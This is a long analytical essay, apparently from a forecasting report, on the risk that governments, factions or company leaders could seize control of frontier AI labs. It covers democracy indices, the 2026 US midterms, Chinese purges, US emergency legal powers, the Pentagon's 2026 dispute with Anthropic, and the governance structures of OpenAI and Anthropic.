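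For a forecast about AI companies, the breakdown is more useful than the total. The experts thought Congress had largely stopped checking the president, while the courts had weakened only slightly. Congress can recover after a single election, but a court that the government has learned to ignore may take much longer.

Nord and colleagues also report that 28 of the 44 countries becoming more autocratic began as democracies, and that democracy has already broken down in 15 of those 28. That 54% is a poor guide to American prospects because the sample includes only declines still under way, which leaves out countries that have recovered. They report that roughly 70% of such declines in recent decades were eventually reversed, though in some cases only after democracy had broken down. The 54% is also a rate of democratic breakdown, which need not involve a self-coup.

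### Whether the experts are too gloomy

Andrew Little and Anne Meng challenged the use of expert ratings as evidence of democratic decline in 2023. They collected facts that do not depend on opinion, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits and how many journalists are in prison. These showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade, whereas expert ratings showed one. Little and Meng suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of heavy news coverage of democratic decline.

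Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that such counts miss the subtler methods that modern leaders use. A ruling party can win fairly counted elections for years after taking over the television stations. The researchers also found little evidence that growing pessimism among the experts explained the decline.

The dispute matters less for the United States in 2025 than for the world average, because many of the American changes can be counted. Nord and colleagues count 225 executive orders that year, compared with 49 laws passed by Congress, and also list the dismissed inspectors general. These counts still need interpretation, since Franklin Roosevelt averaged about 300 executive orders a year while Congress was passing major laws.

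Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that regularly surveys American colleagues, provides a second measure. On its scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of American democracy fell 18%, from 67 after the 2024 election to 55 in February 2025, which is close to V-Dem's figure for the full year. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both projects survey people in the same profession who read the same news. If one group is too gloomy, the other probably is too.

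Nord and colleagues' report includes a commentary by four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, who stand by the data but think some of the report's conclusions are overstated and pay too little attention to uncertainty. For example, the report says the legislature's score lost a third of its value, but a fall from 0.86 to 0.61 is 29%. The investigators object mainly to claims about the world as a whole. V-Dem's steering committee separately called the American drop considerable and gave a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 index, with a 68% chance that the true value lies inside it. A range twice as wide, which would raise that chance to roughly 95%, would still be entirely below the 2024 estimate of 0.75.

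The decline is therefore probably real, though its exact size is doubtful. The experts were rating the same dismissals and disputes with judges that appear among the six signs, so forecasters who have already adjusted for those events should adjust little or not at all for the index. The index is most useful for choosing a reference class. By Nord and colleagues' classification, the United States is not a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, which makes the spotless record of rich liberal democracies a less suitable comparison.

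### The midterms as evidence of restraint

Before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, several signs pointed towards interference. The Justice Department had sued more than 20 states to obtain voter records. In March, Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) warned that the vote would test the limits of America's electoral democracy. When a reporter asked Trump a week before the election whether he would accept the results, he answered, "I will, if they're honest elections" (Stanton, *Three ways Donald Trump appears primed to dispute midterm results*, 2026).

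Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era*, 2026). On election night Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results (New York Times report carried in Oman Observer, *Trump says he will accept election results*, 2026). The Week's *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims* (2026) found that the attempts to tilt the outcome that experts had feared did not happen, and that most losing Republicans accepted defeat. In Utah, the Republican official in charge of elections refused a request from fellow Republicans to delay certifying the results. She had also kept the state's full voter rolls from the Justice Department, which sued her and lost (KSL, *Utah board votes unanimously to certify the midterm election results*).

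Anyone who expected a stolen election should revise that belief. Whether to also lower the forecast of an unlawful seizure depends on why Trump held back.

One possible sign is the Justice Department's lawsuit over Alaska's Senate race. A retired teacher with almost the same name as the Republican senator, Dan Sullivan, was also on the ballot, and Democratic operatives had reportedly helped recruit him to confuse voters. Trump ordered the department to sue, according to The Daily Beast's *Final Senate Seat Finally Called Two Whole Weeks After Election*. The suit sought to block certification if the senator lost by fewer votes than his namesake received. A judge dismissed it days before the election, and the department appealed. The Democrat, Mary Peltola, then won by about 12,000 votes, more than two and a half times the namesake's total. The department asked the appeals court to dismiss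 its case, and the state certified her victory on 23 November, according to KYUK's *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting the clock for challenges and recounts* (2026).

The government had chosen to contest the election lawfully, in court, however weak its argument. It dropped the case because the margin had made it pointless. A Trump adviser told CNN that the national result was "essentially too big to rig". A leader's restraint after such a heavy defeat is weak evidence of what they would do after a close one.

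A leader's acceptance of a landslide defeat is only weak evidence that they have no plans to seize power. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leader without such plans would accept defeat 95% of the time, whatever the margin. A leader with such plans might still accept a landslide defeat 70% of the time, because overturning it would be hopeless. Acceptance would then lower a 1% estimate that the leader has such plans to about 0.74%. After a close election, a leader with such plans might accept defeat only 20% of the time, so acceptance would lower the estimate to about 0.2%.

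Later events weakened some of that reassurance. Within days, Trump asked whether the election had been honest but gave no specific evidence of dishonesty, according to The News International's *'Not Honest'* (2026). CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026) reported that he had ordered a Justice Department probe on impeachment threats. Complaining about an election is much less serious than refusing to leave office, and he was not on the ballot.

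After this result, NPR expects investigations by both chambers from January, an end to the steady confirmation of Trump's judges, and cabinet nominees who need some Democratic votes. These changes should make an unlawful takeover harder to carry out and hide, but they also give a president more reason to act without Congress. Fujimori and Yoon both faced hostile legislatures when they attempted their self-coups, and a leader whose party controls the legislature seldom needs to defy it. The election therefore justifies a small cut in the American forecast, perhaps by a tenth or a fifth. A larger cut would be justified if the president obeyed a court order that denied him something he badly wanted.

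### Purges and factions in China

Most of the six signs are useless in China, where judges answer to the Communist Party, officials routinely profess loyalty to its leader, and no opposition can contest a national election. V-Dem's index is little help either. China's score is already among the lowest, so even a large shift of power within the party would hardly reduce it.

Outsiders can see when senior officials lose their jobs. In China, Xi Jinping leads the party, the state and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The commission had seven members in October 2022. By the end of January 2026, the authorities had removed or begun investigating five of them, leaving only Xi and one general. The five included Zhang Youxia, the commission's most senior general, who had long been regarded as an ally of Xi.

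Xi's purge of generals may mean that he is secure enough to dismiss anyone, or that he feared they were organising against him. Official announcements do not settle the matter, because they cite corruption and breaches of discipline whatever the real reason. Jun Koga Sudduth's research supports the first explanation. She found that dictators tend to purge rivals who are temporarily too weak to stage a coup, since purging strong ones might provoke it. On that evidence, a purge suggests that the leader is strong in the short term, though over a longer period it may leave the surviving officers wondering who will be next.

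Insiders are still the main danger to such leaders. Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two-thirds of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. That share is not a yearly rate and, like the coup data, is weak evidence about a party as strong as China's.

Xi's concentration of power makes a factional seizure less likely while he is healthy, because no rival group controls enough of the party or army to act alone. It also makes his death or sudden illness more dangerous, because he has no obvious successor. Xi is 73, and a man that age has roughly a one-in-ten chance of dying within three years, according to ordinary life tables. Xi's chance is probably lower because he has excellent doctors. His death would probably not lead to a seizure, since Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that autocracies usually survive a leader's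 death in office and that coups seldom follow. Xi's next scheduled opportunity to name an heir is the party congress due in 2027, and naming one should lower the forecast probability of a seizure.

Purges in the civilian ministries may matter as much for AI as purges in the army. Jin Zhuanglong, whose ministry oversees China's technology industry, disappeared from public view at the end of 2024 and had lost his post by the following May. No public evidence connects his removal with AI. A more specific sign that a faction was taking control would be a series of dismissals among the officials who license models and allocate computing hardware, with all the replacements coming from one leader's circle or one security agency.

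The word "illegitimate" is hard to apply in China. In 2018, China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2. Observers would be alarmed if a president in a democracy escaped term limits that easily, but Xi broke no Chinese rule. He would probably not break one by taking personal charge of the country's leading AI companies either. The chain-of-command test can therefore detect only a faction that acts against the leadership.

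Even that test can fail when the leadership is in dispute. In October 1976, less than a month after Mao Zedong died, Hua Guofeng and a few allies used the leaders' own guard unit to arrest the "Gang of Four", a rival faction that included Mao's widow. The party's Politburo met later that night and approved the arrests. It is hard to say whether this was a seizure by a faction or a lawful act by the leadership, because the four people arrested were themselves members of the Politburo. If something similar happened to China's AI programme, the winners could write the order that made their takeover legitimate, and rung 4 of the ladder would resolve as no. The resolution council should therefore decide in advance to consider only orders issued before a takeover began.

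### Britain

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain. In 2026, Nord and colleagues added Britain to their list of countries becoming more autocratic, largely because of a substantial decline in freedom of expression and the media. That decline has little bearing on whether a prime minister would seize a lab.

A prime minister with a secure majority has less reason than a president to act illegally, because Parliament can take over an industry by law, as it did with the coal mines. The governing party can also replace its leader within weeks, as the Conservatives did with Liz Truss in 2022. When Boris Johnson suspended Parliament in 2019, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he had acted unlawfully, and Parliament sat again the next day. If a British government ignored such a ruling, that would be a much stronger sign of executive takeover than any recent change in the country's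 democracy score.

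## Legal and political checks on a government takeover of a lab

A US president who wanted control of an AI company could begin by acting legally. Congress has given presidents wide powers over private business, mostly to deal with wars, shortages and foreign threats, and in 2026 the Trump administration used or threatened to use several of them against AI companies. None of these powers clearly lets a president run an AI company. Forecasters therefore need to know the limits of each power and who would resist a president who exceeded them.

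### What a president can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the broadest of these powers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that it lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue, a power agencies use routinely. It also lets the president make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions national defence seems to require. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

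For an AI company, priority would mean that the Pentagon got the same model as other customers, but sooner. A demand to drop the company's restrictions on use is harder to classify. The government could say it wants the same product on different terms. The company could reply that the restrictions are part of the product, and that the Act doesn't clearly let the government demand a product the company doesn't make. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad language slightly favours the government. The government would have a weaker case for ordering the company to retrain the model, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Such an order might also violate the company's freedom of speech, if courts decide that training a model is a form of expression.

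The Act does not let a president take a company's shares or dismiss its chief executive. The original version included a power to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. Congress last extended the Act through September 2026, so forecasters should check what Congress has done since.

A less famous law, Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, goes further. It is still in force, and it lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a military order for "articles or materials", and run it to fill that order. A data centre might count as a plant, but a model probably does not count as an article or a material, and the power covers only production for the military. Even so, Section 18 is probably the closest thing in American law to a power to seize a lab.

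The other powers mostly let a president hurt a company or restrict its business. The Pentagon can set terms for the AI it buys, but only companies that want to sell to it have to accept them. It can also designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, which shuts the supplier's products out of military systems and stops contractors from using them in their work for the Pentagon. A company can lose a lot of revenue this way without giving officials any access to its models.

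Under export controls, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. That could stop a release altogether at a lab with many foreign customers and researchers. Officials can't use these controls to make a lab hand over its weights or train a different model. But courts are a weak check on their use, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency. A company could still argue that a decision was unconstitutional.

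Emergency economic powers come mainly from a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a president can freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, such as a foreign investor's shares in a lab, but not an American founder's shares. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not authorise President Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein sees that ruling as a sign that judges distrust claims of vast authority based on vague wording, which would also be a problem for an ambitious use of the Defense Production Act.

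### What the steel case settled

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' managers stayed but had to run the mills for the government. A district judge ruled against Truman on 29 April, but an appeals court let him keep the mills while the Supreme Court considered the case. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. He returned the mills at once, and the workers went on strike.

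Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorised Truman's seizure. Being commander-in-chief did not entitle him to take over industries at home. Some statutes, including the Selective Service Act, did allow seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. Congress had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes.

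Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when the president acted against its will. A president who used the Defense Production Act to get priority access to a model would be in the strongest position. One who sent officials to run Anthropic, citing only his role as commander-in-chief, would be in nearly the same position as Truman. Competent government lawyers would probably describe a takeover as "allocating" the lab's data centres to a government project, which would be harder to judge because the Act does mention facilities.

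Truman held the mills for 55 days and gave them up when the final ruling went against him. If he had taken over an AI developer instead, the model question would still resolve as yes, because it requires only seven days of control without lawful authority. The case would reach rung 4 on the ladder of outcomes but not rung 5, because he obeyed the ruling.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

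The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It considered Claude too unreliable to kill without human control, and thought existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

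Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first would label the company a danger to national security and the second would treat it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

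At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), no US company had publicly received such a designation before, and Anthropic's executives said it could cost the company billions of dollars. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

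Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts and filed both cases on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked one designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every point on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had punished the company for criticising it and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Officials had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and were still discussing work with its newer model, Mythos. But Lin rejected the company's claim that the government had violated the separation of powers, the principle behind the steel case.

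The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the opposite view of the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend that designation, weighing one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law covers any supplier who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever the motive. Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely, but it trained restrictions into each new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

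Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law in her case. But its majority thought the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin thought the government was retaliating for public criticism. A future court would have the same difficulty determining the government's motive in a takeover case, since officials will nearly always have a security reason to offer.

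Some of the Pentagon's concerns are reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system. A commander needs to know that a model won't refuse mid-operation. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in non-military work.

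On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The September ruling remains the latest in the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases are weak evidence without a count of the similar requests the court refused.

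This was the most serious public confrontation between the US government and an AI company in 2026, but it does not reach even the lowest rung because Anthropic did not comply and the government gained no control over its models. If Hegseth had used the Act to force Anthropic to retrain Claude and hand over the result, the case would have reached rung 2.

The courts were fast by their own standards, but they still took well over the seven days in the model question. Lin's first order came 27 days after Trump's announcement, and the first ruling against Truman came three weeks after he seized the mills. A judge can sometimes grant a temporary order within days, but a forecaster should mostly expect courts to reverse an unlawful takeover rather than prevent it.

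Courts can reverse an unlawful takeover only if somebody sues. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that the company sues, a 50% chance that it wins, and a 90% chance that the government obeys. The courts would then reverse 27% of such takeovers. If fear of losing chips and permits cut the chance of a lawsuit to 20%, they would reverse only 9%. The danger that companies will give in rather than sue is real. By the time of Hegseth's threat, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed how companies behaved.

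Anthropic had political support. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side in Washington, as did 149 former judges and a group of retired military officers. Congress could have settled the dispute by passing rules for military AI, but it did not.

### Other government actions in 2026

The government came closer to controlling a lab when it cut off access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. That action reaches rung 2 if the order was binding. The Cato Institute's account of export controls on a leading AI company probably describes the same action. The restriction was temporary and apparently ended before any court ruled on it. Export controls are also hard to challenge, so this episode shows better than the Pentagon dispute how officials might gain control without resistance.

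OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. It would reach rung 1 only if an official had asked for the limits, and a request made by phone might never become public. Companies also sometimes limit a release for their own reasons, as Anthropic did when it first withheld Mythos.

The federal equity stakes in AI companies under discussion could give the government very different amounts of control, depending on their terms. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had received a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A golden share in an AI company might include a veto over releasing models. If the owners freely agreed to it, it would not count on the ladder, even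 though officials would gain the same power as on rung 2.

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary commitments, so courts and Congress have had nothing to check. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* describes a framework of outside safety audits and stronger internal controls.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation. The force's report on AI's risks and the government's role is due within 120 days, in early February 2027. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that officials expect the force to leave most risk management to the industry. Clayton has rejected a pause in AI development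 and thinks existing laws can deal with AI's harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Under its charter, the force will report on how the government could respond better to AI threats "under existing authorities". If the force asks Congress for new powers, any later takeover is more likely to be lawful. If it concludes that a law written for steel or aluminium already lets the government direct labs, the risk of an unlawful takeover rises. The force could also continue beyond 120 days or pass its work to a permanent agency. If that agency could issue orders, the handover would matter more than the report.

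An executive order of December 2025 required the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. State laws are among the few rules for AI companies that a president can't waive, so if the task force won a series of cases, the companies would depend more on the federal government. The order itself gives the government no power over a lab, and judges decide whether each state law stands.

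| Episode | Highest rung | Which check held, failed or went untested |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's demands on Anthropic | None | Anthropic's refusal held; the courts split over the designations |
| Cut-off of Mythos and Fable | 2, if the order was binding | Anthropic's objection failed to prevent it; apparently untested in court |
| Restricted preview of GPT-5.6 | 1, if an official asked for the limits | Untested |
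| Talks on equity stakes | None | Untested; owners can still refuse |
| White House accord | None | Untested, because it is voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | None | Untested; its task is to write a report |
| Justice Department task force | None | Courts rule on each state law |

The table contains no transfer of control, but it covers less than a year. It also provides little evidence of how Congress would respond to an attempted takeover, because nobody tested this.

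### The case for and against public ownership

Congress could lawfully nationalise an AI company by passing a statute and paying the owners, since the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. It has taken over whole areas of business before, as when it replaced private airport screeners with federal employees after the attacks of September 2001. In July 2008 it passed a law that let a regulator take control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The regulator did so that September, and shareholders sued for years but mostly lost.

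Supporters of public ownership think the public should make decisions about such a powerful technology. Ackerman wants the government to nationalise the companies now, while an essay on Schneier on Security proposes doing so if they fail financially. Others want the public to share in the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders supported the Intel stake because he thinks taxpayers who subsidise a company deserve a return. His argument justifies a shareholding, but not necessarily control. The case for control has to rest on accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of a private AI company.

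Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, takes the opposite view. He has long argued that innovators should not need the state's permission and that central control of AI would itself be dangerous. Competing companies can try different approaches, and customers can leave a bad company. Cost is another objection, since the leading AI companies are valued in the hundreds of billions of dollars and Congress would have to approve fair compensation.

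For a forecaster, the most important objection is that lawful nationalisation could make a later illegitimate seizure easier. A faction can seize a state project only if one exists, so nationalisation would complete the first step of that route. It would also remove the companies as independent opponents of an abusive president. But it would make it harder for a company's leader to use the AI for personal ends, provided that legislators and independent inspectors could see inside the project. Someone who expects Congress to nationalise the labs should therefore adjust the probability of each route rather than simply raise the overall forecast.

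### How much a seized lab would be worth

A government that took over a lab by force might gain very little. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former member of a frontier lab's technical staff, argues that much of a lab's value lies in skills and judgement that nobody has written down. Researchers often can't explain why one training run succeeds and another disappoints. A few specialists can determine whether a lab leads or trails. They can easily leave, because many are rich enough not to need the job and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

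In jhallard's imagined example, the government forces a lab to retrain its model. The work takes twice as long because staff stop working late and become more cautious. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and managers have to reorganise their teams. Investors become nervous, so the company struggles to pay for the hardware it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for seats on the board. The extra procedures slow the lab down further, customers leave, and officials end up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

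The evidence for this story is thin. jhallard points to Meta, which spent heavily on researchers from rival labs and had still not caught up by early 2026. That shows a leading team is hard to assemble, but not how quickly an existing one would fall apart. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic does not test the argument either. In jhallard's scenario, the lab survives its first fight over contract terms and declines only after the government forces it to retrain a model, which the Pentagon never made Anthropic do.

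A seized lab could also be useful for a while even if it declined. jhallard put the American labs' lead over their Chinese competitors at about seven months in early 2026. If a seized lab stopped improving, its best model might stay ahead of China's for roughly that long, though other American labs could overtake it within weeks. Seizure would therefore be a poor way to win a long technological race, but a president who wanted help with a crackdown or a disputed election might need the model for only a few months. Taking over all the leading labs at once would leave unhappy researchers with no American competitor to join, and those on work visas might have to leave the country if they resigned.

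Automation will further weaken the protection that the threat of departures provides. In jhallard's illustration, as AI does more of the research, a lab may go from depending on 200 irreplaceable researchers to depending on 15 executives, and governments have plenty of experience pressuring executives. A government might also wait until it could take control without losing anything important. The threat of departures should therefore lower the estimated probability of a takeover more for 2027 than for 2029. It should matter most when leaders want the lab to stay at the frontier, and hardly at all when they mainly want to keep it from a rival or critic.

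### China's levers over its companies

Chinese officials have more ways to direct an AI company without taking it over. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work. The state can also buy small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

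China's treatment of Ant Group, a financial technology company, shows what officials can do when a business leader displeases them. In November 2020, shortly after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators, the authorities stopped the company's stock market launch two days before it was due. After a long restructuring that involved no expropriation and needed no judge's approval, Ma gave up control in January 2023, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%.

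An American president would find it hard to do the same in public. Ma could not realistically have sued the regulators and won, as Anthropic did in California, and no Chinese legislature was likely to investigate them. The difference is smaller when American officials make private threats or use powers that courts rarely review. A company in either country might then change course before outsiders knew about the dispute.

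Researchers in China also have less power to resist by leaving. They can move between domestic companies, but the same authorities supervise all of those companies. In 2025 the AI company DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports to stop them travelling abroad. If a security faction took over a Chinese lab, the lab's staff might lose motivation, but the faction could probably stop most of them from taking their knowledge to a foreign competitor.

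## Checks on control inside AI companies

A company's chief executive already has lawful control of its AI work and could misuse it without soldiers or emergency powers. Protection against this has to come from people who can dismiss the chief executive and from limits on what any one person can do with the systems. OpenAI's founders worried about this early on. The AI Futures Project quotes an email that emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned Musk against creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

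### Who can dismiss the leader

OpenAI has one board for its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and another for its business. The foundation appoints the directors of the business, who can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its owners' profits against a stated public purpose. The foundation was to own only about a quarter of it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but its power to appoint directors doesn't depend on the size of that stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI needs the foundation's written approval to sell the company, change its mission or create most kinds of new shares that carry votes on directors. OpenAI can therefore sell more shares to investors without giving them control of the board. The foundation must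 also give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors.

Delaware attached similar conditions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. A foundation committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings but cannot serve as a company director. Page Hedley, a former employee who campaigned against the restructuring, called the mission-only rule and the committee's powers "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

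These conditions leave two gaps. A leader can use a model privately without releasing it. And only two foundation directors, including Kolter, have to stay off the company's board, so most of the people responsible for removing the company's directors may be those same directors. Robert Weissman, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying it had never imposed its values on the business. However, the nonprofit did once try to install a new chief executive.

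Anthropic changed its voting structure in 2026. Its founders previously had no extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a single special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the shares began trading on 19 November.

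Anthropic's seven founders each have one vote on how to cast the special share, so four of them can normally decide. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The arrangement starts to expire only once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, and International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a further 450-day transition. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could cast most of the votes on ordinary matters, so forecasters should track how many founders remain.

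The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. It would have to act through the directors it elects, which works only if it fills its seats. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-seat board had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei entitled to break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but on other matters the trust's directors could not outvote the rest.

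It is less clear who can overrule the trust. Before the share sale, the company's charter gave shareholders no way to do so without the trust's consent, so loops inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. After reading the new filing, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees receive a class of share that votes only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is a real check on a chief executive acting alone but a weak one on founders with employees' support. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its four current trustees come from global health, national security, central banking and physics, so they would need technical help to recognise a secret loyalty.

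The other leading labs have simpler structures. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose management can replace the lab's head, Demis Hassabis. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta and is both its chairman and its chief executive. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and Musk has long held most of SpaceX's votes.

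| Lab | Who can dismiss its leader | Who chooses those people | Can the leader block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The foundation's board | Not alone |
| Anthropic | The company's board | The trust chooses a majority; shareholders, led by the founders, choose the rest | Not alone |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can outvote other shareholders to elect | No |
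| Meta | Meta's board | Zuckerberg | Yes, by replacing the board |
| xAI | SpaceX's board | Musk | Yes, by replacing the board |

The model question would resolve as yes only if someone took control against the will of those who lawfully hold it. Zuckerberg and Musk already lawfully control Meta and xAI, so they could concentrate power over their labs much further before that happened. They still owe legal duties to other shareholders, and secretly making a company's models serve one person would probably breach those duties. But a low forecast of seizure at either company may only reflect how much control these men already have.

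### OpenAI's board crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, but he was back by the following Wednesday. The board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the outsiders voted Altman out. They said he had not been consistently candid with them but gave no details. They had the legal authority to dismiss him. No investor had a vote on the board, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

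Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and could hire its staff. On Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The employees also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and that sale was in doubt without Altman. The directors had appointed two interim chief executives in three days and risked losing almost all of the company's staff. They agreed to reinstate Altman, and of the four who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

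Some people conclude that formal authority over a lab does little to constrain a leader whom staff and investors support. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make 700 people work for someone else. If this conclusion is right, a popular chief executive caught misusing the company's models might keep the job, and a trust or foundation with strong legal powers would offer little protection.

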